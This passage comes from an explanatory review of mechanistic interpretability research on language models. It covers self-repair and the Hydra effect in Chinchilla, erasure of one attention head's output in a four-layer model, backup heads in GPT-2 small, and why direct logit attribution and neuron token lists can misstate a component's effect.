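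The researchers named the increase in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one attention head becomes more important, and the logit still falls on average.

Researchers who had earlier found "backup heads" in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout was the cause, since it randomly disables parts of a model during training, and such training would favor backups. Chinchilla's training used no dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so have a similar result.

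### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues call these examples largely anecdotal, so they defined a measure that they could apply to every layer and prompt. Write D for a later layer's direct effect in the intact run and D′ for its direct effect after the ablation. Then

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (D′ − D)

For an ablated attention layer, the sum starts with the MLP in the same layer, because that MLP comes after the attention.

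Any change in the logits has to arrive through some component's direct effect. So if σ barely changes, and total effects are again intact minus altered,

total effect = direct effect − compensatory effect

The compensatory effect is therefore the indirect effect with its sign reversed. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the top token's logit, and after its ablation the later layers together add 1.4 more than before. The compensatory effect is 1.4, and the logit falls by only 0.6.

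The term "compensatory effect" fits the middle layers better than the early ones. If an early layer has a direct effect of zero and ablating it lowers the logit by 3, the compensatory effect is −3. The logit falls because the later layers have lost an input they depend on, not because they have compensated for anything.

For each attention layer, the researchers plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect across the prompts and fitted a straight line. The fit was best at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. The 92% measures how closely the points fit the line, not how much of the loss the later layers restored. If they restored 70% on every prompt, the line would have a slope of 0.7 and explain 100% of the variance. If they restored 40% on some prompts and all of it on others, the average could still be 70%, but the fit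 would be worse.

The slope measures how much of the lost logit later layers restore, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating one of these middle layers therefore still lowers the top token's logit, but by less than a third of the layer's direct effect.

### Later attention and later MLPs

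The compensatory effect is the sum of two responses. Later attention layers contribute more, and later MLPs subtract less. McGrath and colleagues separated the two and found that their balance shifts with depth. When they ablated early layers, changes in later attention accounted for more of the effect. At layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs.

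At the layer with the closest fit, there is hardly any Hydra effect in the narrow sense, because almost no other component takes over for the ablated attention layer. The later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less because the ablation left them less to counteract.

This matters for token lists because, as the toy functions for erasure and self-repair showed, unembedding overstates a layer's effect when later MLPs erase its output in every run, but not when a backup becomes active only after an ablation.

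Newer work casts some doubt on whether such backups exist. Ahmad and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-2 small on the task that first revealed backup heads, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with *Mary*. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the upstream signal, and all seven were counterweights, like most of the components in their true-or-false task. The growth of attention layer 20 in Chinchilla could have the same explanation, but McGrath and colleagues did not vary the signal in steps.

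The split between attention and MLPs also relies on direct effects, so, like a token list, it misses any effect a layer has through later layers. Suppose a later attention layer responds to an ablation by writing a signal that an MLP turns into a higher logit. The measure attributes the whole improvement to the MLP. The sum over all later layers is still correct, but the division among them shows only which layers changed the logit directly.

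Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the size of this discrepancy in the Pythia models. Using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John, they zeroed attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other attention heads responded with a net direct contribution of only 0.07 logits. When the researchers also held the heads that had responded most strongly at their intact values, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits, more than four times the net contribution. Some of the gap may come from heads whose responses cancel in the sum, and some from effects that pass through later components.

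The same study suggests that the 70% figure does not hold for other models. Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about a quarter. In a separate test on new sentences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's size, restored about a third of a somewhat larger loss.

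One reason is that the small model had more suppression to release. Certain heads lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, these heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The Pythia experiments zeroed selected heads instead of resampling whole layers, and they used one type of sentence, so they don't contradict the Chinchilla result. But they show that the amount of compensation varies widely between models.

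### The objection to reading layers by unembedding

McGrath and colleagues argue that anyone who interprets a layer by unembedding its output assumes that only its direct effect is meaningful. They name the token lists of Geva and colleagues as an example. They also expect neurons in the erasing MLPs to be hard to label, because these neurons respond to the model's own intermediate results and may not correspond to anything in the text.

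For early layers, which affect the prediction almost entirely through later ones, the objection is convincing.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence against token lists in the middle layers than it appears, because the study scored only one token per prompt, while a token list ranks the whole vocabulary. If a neuron adds 2 to the logits of both *coffee* and *tea*, and later MLPs remove 70% of whatever earlier layers add to any token, both effects shrink to 0.6 and the list keeps its order. A label such as "promotes drinks" is then still correct, though it exaggerates the effect. But if the later MLPs remove 70% only from the top prediction, *coffee*, then *coffee* gains 0.6 and *tea* gains 2, so the neuron mainly promotes the model's second choice. The Chinchilla measurements are consistent with both cases. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether measuring more tokens would show that the erasing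 components recalibrate the prediction.

The researchers don't recommend ablation as a replacement. Automated searches that rank components by total effect would rank them partly by how well the rest of the network compensates for their removal, and the researchers expect the network to compensate more for the more important components.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

A second Chinchilla study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), compared the direct and total effects of individual attention heads. It examined how the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. The study used the larger model because Chinchilla 7B chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the 70B model did so 68% of the time.

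The researchers defined a component's direct effect as its contribution to the correct letter's logit minus its average contribution to all four letters' logits, and averaged this over 128 questions. Of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

They then measured each of the 45 components' total effect by running the model on one question and replacing the component's output with its output from another. The score was the change in the model's output for the letter that was correct for the second question. This tests whether the component's output can shift the model towards a different answer, whereas McGrath and colleagues' ablations tested how much the model loses without it.

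The total effects followed the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation. They suggest later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, which would resemble the erasure in the 7B model, but they didn't test this. Combining activations from two different questions, or holding σ fixed when calculating the direct effect, could also have contributed to the difference.

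Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) showed the opposite discrepancy, with a small direct effect and a very large total effect. This head attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and brings information about it to the last position. Later heads, which the researchers call correct letter heads, attend to one of the four labels based on this information and copy that letter to the output. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any component in the model.

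To check this route, the researchers used path patching. They changed what the correct letter heads received from each earlier component at the last position, and measured how much those heads attended to the right label. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. The route explains why unembedding is so uninformative for this head. Its output affects where later heads attend, so it doesn't have to resemble any of the letters the model might produce.

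Some MLPs contribute to the answer only indirectly, because their outputs are at earlier positions in the prompt than the final logits. At the position of each label, a large set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthens the information about which letter is written there. The correct letter heads then copy that information to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues found these MLPs by multiplying MLP outputs by the weights of a correct letter head before applying W_U, so that the projection included the head that copies the information.

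The comparison for individual components is noisy. When the researchers repeated it on 1,024 questions, each component's total effect varied greatly between questions. When the answer was B, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. For these reasons, they decided not to remove components with a low total effect from their list. Some of the disagreement between direct and total effects may therefore come from the experiment itself.

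Inserting all 45 components' outputs from the second question at once recovered most of the model's accuracy on that question, as their direct effects suggested. A high direct effect was therefore a good way to find components near the end of the computation, but it was a poor measure of how much any single component mattered.

### From whole layers to single neurons

The Chinchilla 7B study examined whole layers rather than neurons, and McGrath and colleagues say that layers are probably too coarse a unit. The 92% figure and the slope below one also come from ablating attention layers, while the neurons that researchers read through W_U are in MLPs.

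A result for a layer can't simply be divided among its neurons. If one neuron adds 5 to the top token and another subtracts 4, the layer's direct effect is 1. Later layers might respond to this total and offset 70% of it, or they might cancel most of the first neuron's contribution and none of the second's. Ablating the whole layer cannot distinguish between these cases.

The size of the change could also matter, because removing one neuron alters the stream far less than removing a layer does. If later layers respond in proportion to the change, they offset the same fraction of a small loss as of a large one, but if they respond only above some threshold, they may not offset the loss of a single neuron at all. McGrath and colleagues describe the effects they saw as approximately linear, but their lines are drawn across different prompts and don't show what happens as one prompt's signal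 gradually weakens. The stepped experiments by Ahmad and colleagues on individual neurons support a proportional response. The two studies may not be fully independent, because Ahmad and colleagues took their facts from a collection that could be the one McGrath and colleagues used, since both have 1,209 records.

Measurements on neurons show a wider range than the layer results. Of the two groups of neurons that Oh and colleagues examined, one kept about three quarters of its direct effect and the other kept less than a tenth, compared with about 30% in Chinchilla's middle layers. An average over a whole layer could hide the presence of both kinds of neurons.

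Even with compensation, a single neuron can have a large total effect. Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B whose token list has *true* and *yes* at the top and *false* at the bottom. When they gave it the activation it would have had on a statement with the opposite truth value, the model's margin in favour of the right verdict fell by 53%. The list describes this neuron's role well. However, of the many other components they had selected with words for truth or falsity on their lists, some had no effect on the verdict and others worked against it.

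*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives more support to direct effects. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and calculated the direct contributions of individual neurons and attention channels (single coordinates of a head's output). For a typical prediction, the model still produced the same token when he zeroed all but eight of these components at that position and let the eight recompute their outputs. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the token in 115 tests. Oskin also reports that a component's share of the direct contribution predicts how much the model's performance drops when he deletes it.

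This result fits the multiple-choice study, where the group with the largest direct effects also recovered most of the performance. It is weaker evidence about neurons with small direct effects, which could include many that work like L24 H18. Depth also matters, because reading a neuron from its token list assumes that its vector reaches the output unchanged. Oskin found that a vector added before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one added in the last third of the model can keep up to eight tenths.

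The direct contributions Oskin calculates also include each neuron's activation. From the output vector alone, he could only narrow what a neuron promotes to about a seventh of the vocabulary.

The restriction to factual prompts may be less of a problem. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's outputs on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, in five of seven model families. MLPs make most of these corrections, as they do near the end of Chinchilla. But the corrections are strongest in the first two thirds of each model and were measured in the residual stream, not in the logits, so they may be a different process from the one by which late MLPs lower the top token's logit in Chinchilla.

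## A four-layer model that erases one head's output

In Chinchilla, late MLPs seem to cancel part of what earlier layers write, but experiments on whole layers can't trace the cancellation to particular components. Janiak, Rager and colleagues traced this kind of cancellation to individual attention heads in a four-layer model in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023; published at a workshop in November 2024). They found a head in the first layer whose output stays in the residual stream until six heads in the third layer remove most of it. Unembedding the first-layer head's output is misleading because it ignores this removal, and the same problem could affect neurons.

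### Why a model might clear its residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the dimensions of the residual stream to memory. Anything a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and space is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers. If only the early layers need some information, deleting it afterwards makes room for something else.

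Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such "memory management". Some neurons have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors, so they may delete what they read. Some attention heads mostly attend to the current token and write back something close to the negative of what they read. But Elhage and colleagues caution that these components might delete information only in some cases. For example, a component that removes a wrong guess helps compute the answer and doesn't just free space.

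Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a later component removing an earlier component's output after other components have used it. They looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions.

### The projection ratio

To measure how much of one vector b is present in another vector a, the researchers use the projection ratio:

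PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the output of the component under study, and a is either the stream at some point or the output of another component. Suppose a head writes (3, 4), whose squared length is 25:

| | Vector | Projection ratio onto (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the head writes | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Stream after the head writes | (7, 1) | 1 |
| Output of a later head | (−3, −3) | −0.84 |
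| Stream after the later head writes | (4, −2) | 0.16 |

The ratios add the same way the vectors do, so 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. This lets a researcher first check whether an output remains in the stream and then find the components that remove it.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a later component could have moved it to another direction. Oskin describes such a move in his 12-layer model, where the first two layers erase the input token and store it in directions that don't line up with the vocabulary. For a token list, moving information is as much of a problem as deleting it, because the original direction no longer carries the information to the output.

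### Six heads that write against L0H2

Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked the output of every component. The most interesting results came from head 2 in layer 0, or L0H2 (the layers are numbered 0 to 3). The ratio is about 1 after L0H2 writes to the stream, and it stays there until the end of layer 1. It falls to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 write.

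Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently counteract L0H2's output. Their combined output has a median ratio of −0.907, so they typically remove 90.7% of what L0H2 wrote. In a quarter of cases they remove less than 70%, and in another quarter more than 112.8%.

The six heads do this without any ablation, so it isn't self-repair. Unembedding L0H2's output therefore gives logits that the six heads largely cancel before the model makes its prediction.

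### Removing L0H2's output from the value inputs

A negative projection ratio doesn't show that the later heads respond to L0H2. They might write a similar vector on every text, one that happens to point opposite to L0H2's output. This is plausible here because L0H2's output favours the same tokens on very different texts, so a fixed vector could cancel much of it.

To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only where the erasing heads compute their values. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. The erasing heads therefore attended to the same positions as before but could no longer copy anything that L0H2 had written.

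With this change, the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the median ratio of the individual erasing heads was close to zero. So the heads do read L0H2's output and write its negative. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. (If the ratio had been exactly 1 before layer 2, the two figures would give 90%.)

In the altered run, the ratio fell again after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase L0H2's output. Normally, the six heads leave little of it for them to remove.

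### Why 61% and 90.7% measure different things

The projection ratio describes vectors in the stream, but direct logit attribution is about logits. Janiak and colleagues therefore took 30 samples of training data and found the model's two most likely next tokens at every position. They calculated how much L0H2's output contributes directly to the difference between those tokens' logits, and did the same for the six erasing heads. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depends on L0H2, which is the normal output minus the output when L0H2's contribution is missing from the input.

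The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613. For each logit L0H2 appears to add to the difference, the erasing heads remove about 0.61 on average.

Counting only the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2 changes the correlation substantially. An early version of the study used the whole output and found a correlation of only −0.159. The researchers attribute this weak correlation to the heads' other functions, which affect the logits in unrelated ways.

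The 61% is lower than the 90.7% partly because a vector can lose most of its length without losing much of its effect on a particular pair of tokens. Suppose the two coordinates in the numerical example are the logits of tokens A and B. The first head adds 3 to A and 4 to B, which gives B a lead of 1. The later head subtracts 3 from both, which removes 84% of the first head's output according to the projection ratio but leaves B's lead at 1. If the later head had written (0, −1) instead, it would have removed only 16% of the output but all of B's lead.

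The statistics also differ. The 90.7% is a median over positions and includes everything the six heads write along L0H2's direction. The slope comes from a line fitted to scattered points, and the scatter makes the line flatter. Dividing the slope by the correlation shows that the erasing heads' contributions vary about 87% as widely as L0H2's.

The logit measurement is the more relevant one for someone reading a token list. A correlation of −0.702 means L0H2's contribution explains only about half of the variance in the erasing heads' contribution, so the erasing heads cancel more for some pairs of tokens than for others. They could therefore change which tokens L0H2 promotes most.

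### Four prompts that mislead direct attribution

The researchers then looked for cases in which direct logit attribution would lead someone to the wrong conclusion. They found four tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently line up with L0H2's output, and for each they wrote a prompt that makes the token the natural continuation:

| Prompt | Most likely next token | Second most likely | Difference in logits |
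|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | *bottom* | *top* | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | *State* | *University* | 1.89 |
| `class MyClass:` followed by an indented `def` | `__` | `get` | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | *Church* | *church* | 0.94 |

Direct logit attribution assigns L0H2 substantial credit for the model's choice on all four prompts. In the first, for example, the head appears to help the model predict *bottom* as the opposite of *top*.

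Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with 300 different samples of unrelated text of the same length and recalculated its credit, which stayed about the same. L0H2 favours *bottom* over *top* even when the text it processes has nothing to do with cupboards. They repeated the test with four other heads that had the most credit on these prompts, and the credit of those heads changed drastically.

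### What the unchanged credit shows

L0H2 gives *bottom* the same advantage on any text, so it can't have computed the answer from the sentence about the cupboard. High credit on one prompt is therefore not evidence that a head computed that prompt's answer.

Janiak and colleagues go further and conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Whether this is true depends on what replaces L0H2's output. If the replacement is zero, the direct effect equals the credit, which is substantial. If the replacement is L0H2's output on unrelated text, the direct effect is close to zero because the two outputs give nearly the same logits. L0H2 thus behaves like a constant preference for certain tokens, whatever the prompt. This preference can still help decide between two tokens when their logits differ by only 1.07.

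The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the test on the value inputs. The four prompts alone don't show it, because a head with a constant output would get the same misleading credit even if no later component cancelled any of that output. A head could also compute the right answer from the prompt and have its output erased afterwards, in which case its credit would change with the input.

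L0H2's total effect could still be nonzero despite the unchanged credit, because the researchers recalculated the head's own contribution but didn't measure how the model's prediction changed. L0H2's output is almost fully present in the stream until layer 2, so the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 and the attention heads in layer 1 can all use it. If the memory-management explanation is correct, at least some of them do. The study doesn't identify any component that uses L0H2's output before the erasing heads remove it, or any that uses the freed space afterwards.

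The choice of replacement text adds to the uncertainty. The researchers don't know exactly what L0H2 does, but they note that it resembles heads that pass on information about a token's position. Such a head would write almost the same output for any text of the same length, even if the rest of the model depended on it heavily. A better test of how much the model depends on L0H2 would be to zero its output, or insert its output from a different position, and then let all later components respond.

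### Applying the advice to neurons

Janiak and colleagues recommend measuring direct attribution over varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers. If L0H2 always adds 0.5 to the lead of *bottom* over *top*, its direct attribution is +0.5 when *bottom* is correct and −0.5 when *top* is correct, which averages to zero over equal numbers of both.

This averaging only catches constant preferences. A head that promotes the correct answer on every prompt would still have a high average even if later heads erased its output. The researchers also recommend using activation patching to measure indirect effects, which covers this case.

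A neuron's token list involves no prompts to average over. But a neuron whose activation is nearly the same on all texts has a constant preference like L0H2's. A researcher can detect this by comparing the neuron's activation on the text in question with its average activation. The projection ratio also works for neurons, with b set to the neuron's output, and requires only ordinary runs of the model.

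The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how many neurons would fail these checks. Janiak and colleagues say further research is needed to find out how far the results generalize to other components and model sizes.

### Evidence from larger models

Several later studies have found layers in larger models that write against the stream, but these studies don't track a single head's output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream it was added to. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model wrote partly against the stream, while those in the second half reinforced it. This comparison can't show which component's output a layer is removing. The researchers also point out that if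 a layer erases one thing and writes something new, the measurement misses the new part.

The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* traces individual features rather than the whole stream, and reports which layers add or remove them. These features are directions that an auxiliary network identifies as potentially meaningful.

The closest parallel to the test on the value inputs comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, they varied the strength of one layer's output in the next layer's input, from zero to double its normal size. The reversal grew roughly in proportion, so it depends on what the previous layer wrote. But this reversal happens in the very next layer, mostly in MLPs, whereas L0H2's output lasts through all of layer 1 before attention heads remove it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest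 that each layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, give a simpler explanation. They studied ten models with gated MLPs, of up to 8 billion parameters, and found that the MLPs shrink whatever they read by between 15% and 46% on average. Removing the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input made the MLP oppose that output less, as expected. But the MLPs opposed the same layer's output from a different token just as strongly or slightly more, and in nine of the ten models they opposed a random direction almost as much.

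Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace this to neurons whose gates are closed. The gates' activation functions return small negative numbers instead of zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed. The researchers trained a small Qwen model further while gradually removing the negative part of the function, and the outputs of neighbouring layers stopped opposing each other on average. The average cosine between them rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the function unchanged.

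The averages range from 15% to 46%, but individual directions vary widely, and the MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of them. The MLPs could therefore strengthen a neuron's effect on some tokens on its list while weakening it on others.

General shrinking of this kind is unlikely to explain the erasure of L0H2's output, because the MLPs in GELU-4L have no gates, attention heads do most of the erasing, and almost all of the output disappears in a single step. But Janiak and colleagues did not compare L0H2's output with a random direction of the same size. Adding such a direction to the value inputs of the six heads would show whether the heads specifically remove L0H2's output or also suppress many other directions.

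## Self-repair on ordinary text

The six heads in GELU-4L cancel L0H2's output in every ordinary run. Researchers first noticed compensation when they disabled a few attention heads in GPT-2 small and other heads took over their function. Later experiments on ordinary text found similar compensation in several model families, but it was partial and erratic, and some of it came from the final normalisation rather than from any component.

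### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the answer is *Mary*. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. The researchers sorted 26 attention heads into seven groups by function, though the published version of the paper lists 28 heads.

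Three heads called name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Unembedding works well on these heads. Passing a name's vector through one of them and then through W_U put the same name among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

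Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Other late heads, which normally contribute little, then began to copy the correct name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and warned that ablating components can reveal a different structure from the one the intact model uses.

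In GPT-2 small, most of the response to weakened heads comes from L10H7, a head that is active even when nothing is disrupted. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from L9H6 and L9H9 in steps, as in their true-or-false task. As the signal fell from normal to neutral, L10H7's contribution to the correct name's lead rose by 0.89 logits. The strongest backup head gained only 0.13, and two of the seven backup heads they tested showed no measurable response.

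One compensating head can also obscure another's response. L11H10's response to the weakened signal was small and curved because the head depends on the name movers largely through L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became linear and almost four times as steep.

### Measuring the repair of one head

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour on general text. They resample-ablated single attention heads in three Pythia models, three sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and measured how much the correct next token's logit changed. The text was up to a million tokens of The Pile, the training data of the Pythia models. They shifted the logits to average zero over the vocabulary.

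Self-repair, as before, is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, with losses counted as negative. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. If its output is replaced with its output on unrelated text, which contributes about zero, the direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this negative case breakage, because later components work worse without the head. Breakage was typical in early layers, while later layers typically showed repair.

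Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the averages cover only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on these tokens. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating the head still lowered the logit a little.

The amount of repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but on some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the repair was larger than the direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. The other two heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and change in logit. One of them, L20H14, often had a large direct effect, so the rest of the model may make up for nearly all of it.

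Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is noisy even when only a single head is ablated. They had suspected that earlier results were noisy because ablating a whole layer is so drastic. Their data rule out any fixed percentage of repair for all late heads, such as the 70% that later layers restored in the middle of Chinchilla 7B. Researchers therefore can't estimate a head's total effect on a token by reducing its direct effect by a standard percentage.

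### Repair through normalisation

Repair also appeared for heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, where only the final normalisation can compensate. Attention and the MLP in each layer of these models read the same input, so the last MLP cannot respond to changes in the output of that layer's heads.

Let S be the normalisation scale in the intact run and S′ the scale after the ablation. The intact stream, divided by S′ instead of S, gives S/S′ times the original logit. The change in the head's output, also divided by S′, gives S/S′ times the change in its direct effect. Subtracting the original logit leaves

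change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The algebra is the same as for the year neurons in GPT-2 small, where the term containing the existing logit was negligible. That term matters more here because the existing logit can be many times larger than the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The existing logit grows by 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the direct loss becomes 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, even though no later component has changed its output.

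This repair does much less for the prediction than the numbers suggest, because the smaller scale raises the positive logits of competing tokens as well. The table adds a rival token with a logit of 13, which the head doesn't affect directly:

| S/S′ | Change in the correct token's logit | Change in its lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| 1.04 | +0.08 | −0.44 |

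At a ratio of 1.04, ablating a helpful head raises the correct token's logit, but the token still loses most of the 0.5 relative to its rival. Probabilities depend on differences between logits, so measuring only one logit can overstate how much the prediction recovers. The gain is larger relative to an unlikely token. For example, if the two logits differ by 10, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2.

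The scale tends to shrink after an ablation because it is proportional to the length of the residual stream. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components usually promote it too, so their outputs point in similar directions. Removing the head's output shortens the stream, and substituting its output on unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda checked this on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, the scale shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

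To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair overall, the researchers added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the repair to normalisation. They divided this remainder by the head's direct effect on each token, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged it over the tokens with the highest direct effects. In many layers of most models, the average was around 30%.

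Rushing and Nanda warn that this figure shows that the mechanism exists but does not measure it precisely. Many direct effects are close to zero, and dividing by them produces very large ratios. Without the cap and token selection, some averages reached thousands of percent in either direction. The cap also biases the average. If the ratio is −50% on half of the tokens and +50% on the other half, the true average is zero, but the capped average is 25%.

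The paper also describes the 30% figure in two ways, as a share of the direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. The calculation supports only the first. If the model restores 60% of a head's direct effect in total and normalisation restores 30%, normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute much less to normalisation, at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they examined most closely. But they replaced an upstream neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, or an exaggerated version of that value, which can leave the length of the residual stream unchanged or increase it. They accept that the scale shrinks when researchers delete a component's output, so their result doesn't refute the 30% estimate. It does show that normalisation can't explain the neurons that switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it,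 because dividing by a different positive number never changes a sign.

### Neurons that erase less after an ablation

Repair can also happen because the ablation leaves less to erase, so later components erase less. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had found it in whole MLPs, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons.

One of their examples is L10H11, a head just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. On the same tokens, the MLP as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only its total direct effect would miss the erasing neurons inside it.

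A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The researchers ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the final MLP's neurons by how much each repaired on each token, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron repaired at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40% of cases.

The top neuron can vary from token to token, however. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired L10H11 the most on each token in Pythia-160M, no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. They suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of output, which would explain why the same neurons often reappear within a prompt but not across prompts.

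These rankings make repair look more concentrated than it is. Among 11,008 changes, a few will be large and positive even if most of the others cancel out, and the combined change from the top neurons can exceed the layer's total repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel, but whose absolute values add up to a non-negligible total. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the intact run, so the evidence that repair comes from reduced erasure is weakest in the largest model they studied.

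The focus on the final layer may also have left out neurons in earlier layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, and that this is why previous studies found compensating components only in late layers.

### What an erasing neuron's token list omits

The bottom of an erasing neuron's token list shows which tokens the neuron lowers when its activation is positive. For a neuron in the final layer, the list can describe its direct effect accurately, but it doesn't show when the neuron acts or why. Suppose a neuron has *Paris*, *Lyon* and *Marseille* at the bottom of its list. If it responds to earlier heads that have already promoted *Paris*, it will be most active when the model is about to output *Paris*, often correctly. A reader who sees only the list might mistakenly conclude that the neuron prevents the model from naming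 French cities where they don't belong.

Ahmad and colleagues found that a neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B slightly opposes the right verdict, by 0.04 logits on true statements and 0.06 on false ones. Its token list misleadingly suggests that it favours the verdict "true", since the tokens it lowers most include *lie*, *lies* and *lying*, and those it raises most are meaningless fragments. When the researchers replaced the activation of the layer-18 neuron described earlier with its activation on the opposite statement, the layer-23 neuron supported the right verdict instead, by about 0.02 logits on both kinds of statement.

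These effects are tiny, but the late Gemma neuron mentioned earlier showed the same switch with much larger effects. Both neurons' token lists stayed the same because the lists depend only on the weights.

The input weights provide some of the missing information. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output vectors of important upstream neurons with the input weights of later components. Later components tended to respond more strongly to changes in the upstream signal when their input weights were better aligned with the upstream output vectors, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison uses only the size of the alignment, not its sign, so it can suggest which upstream neuron drives a later one but not whether the later neuron opposes or reinforces it.

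### Which number is the true effect

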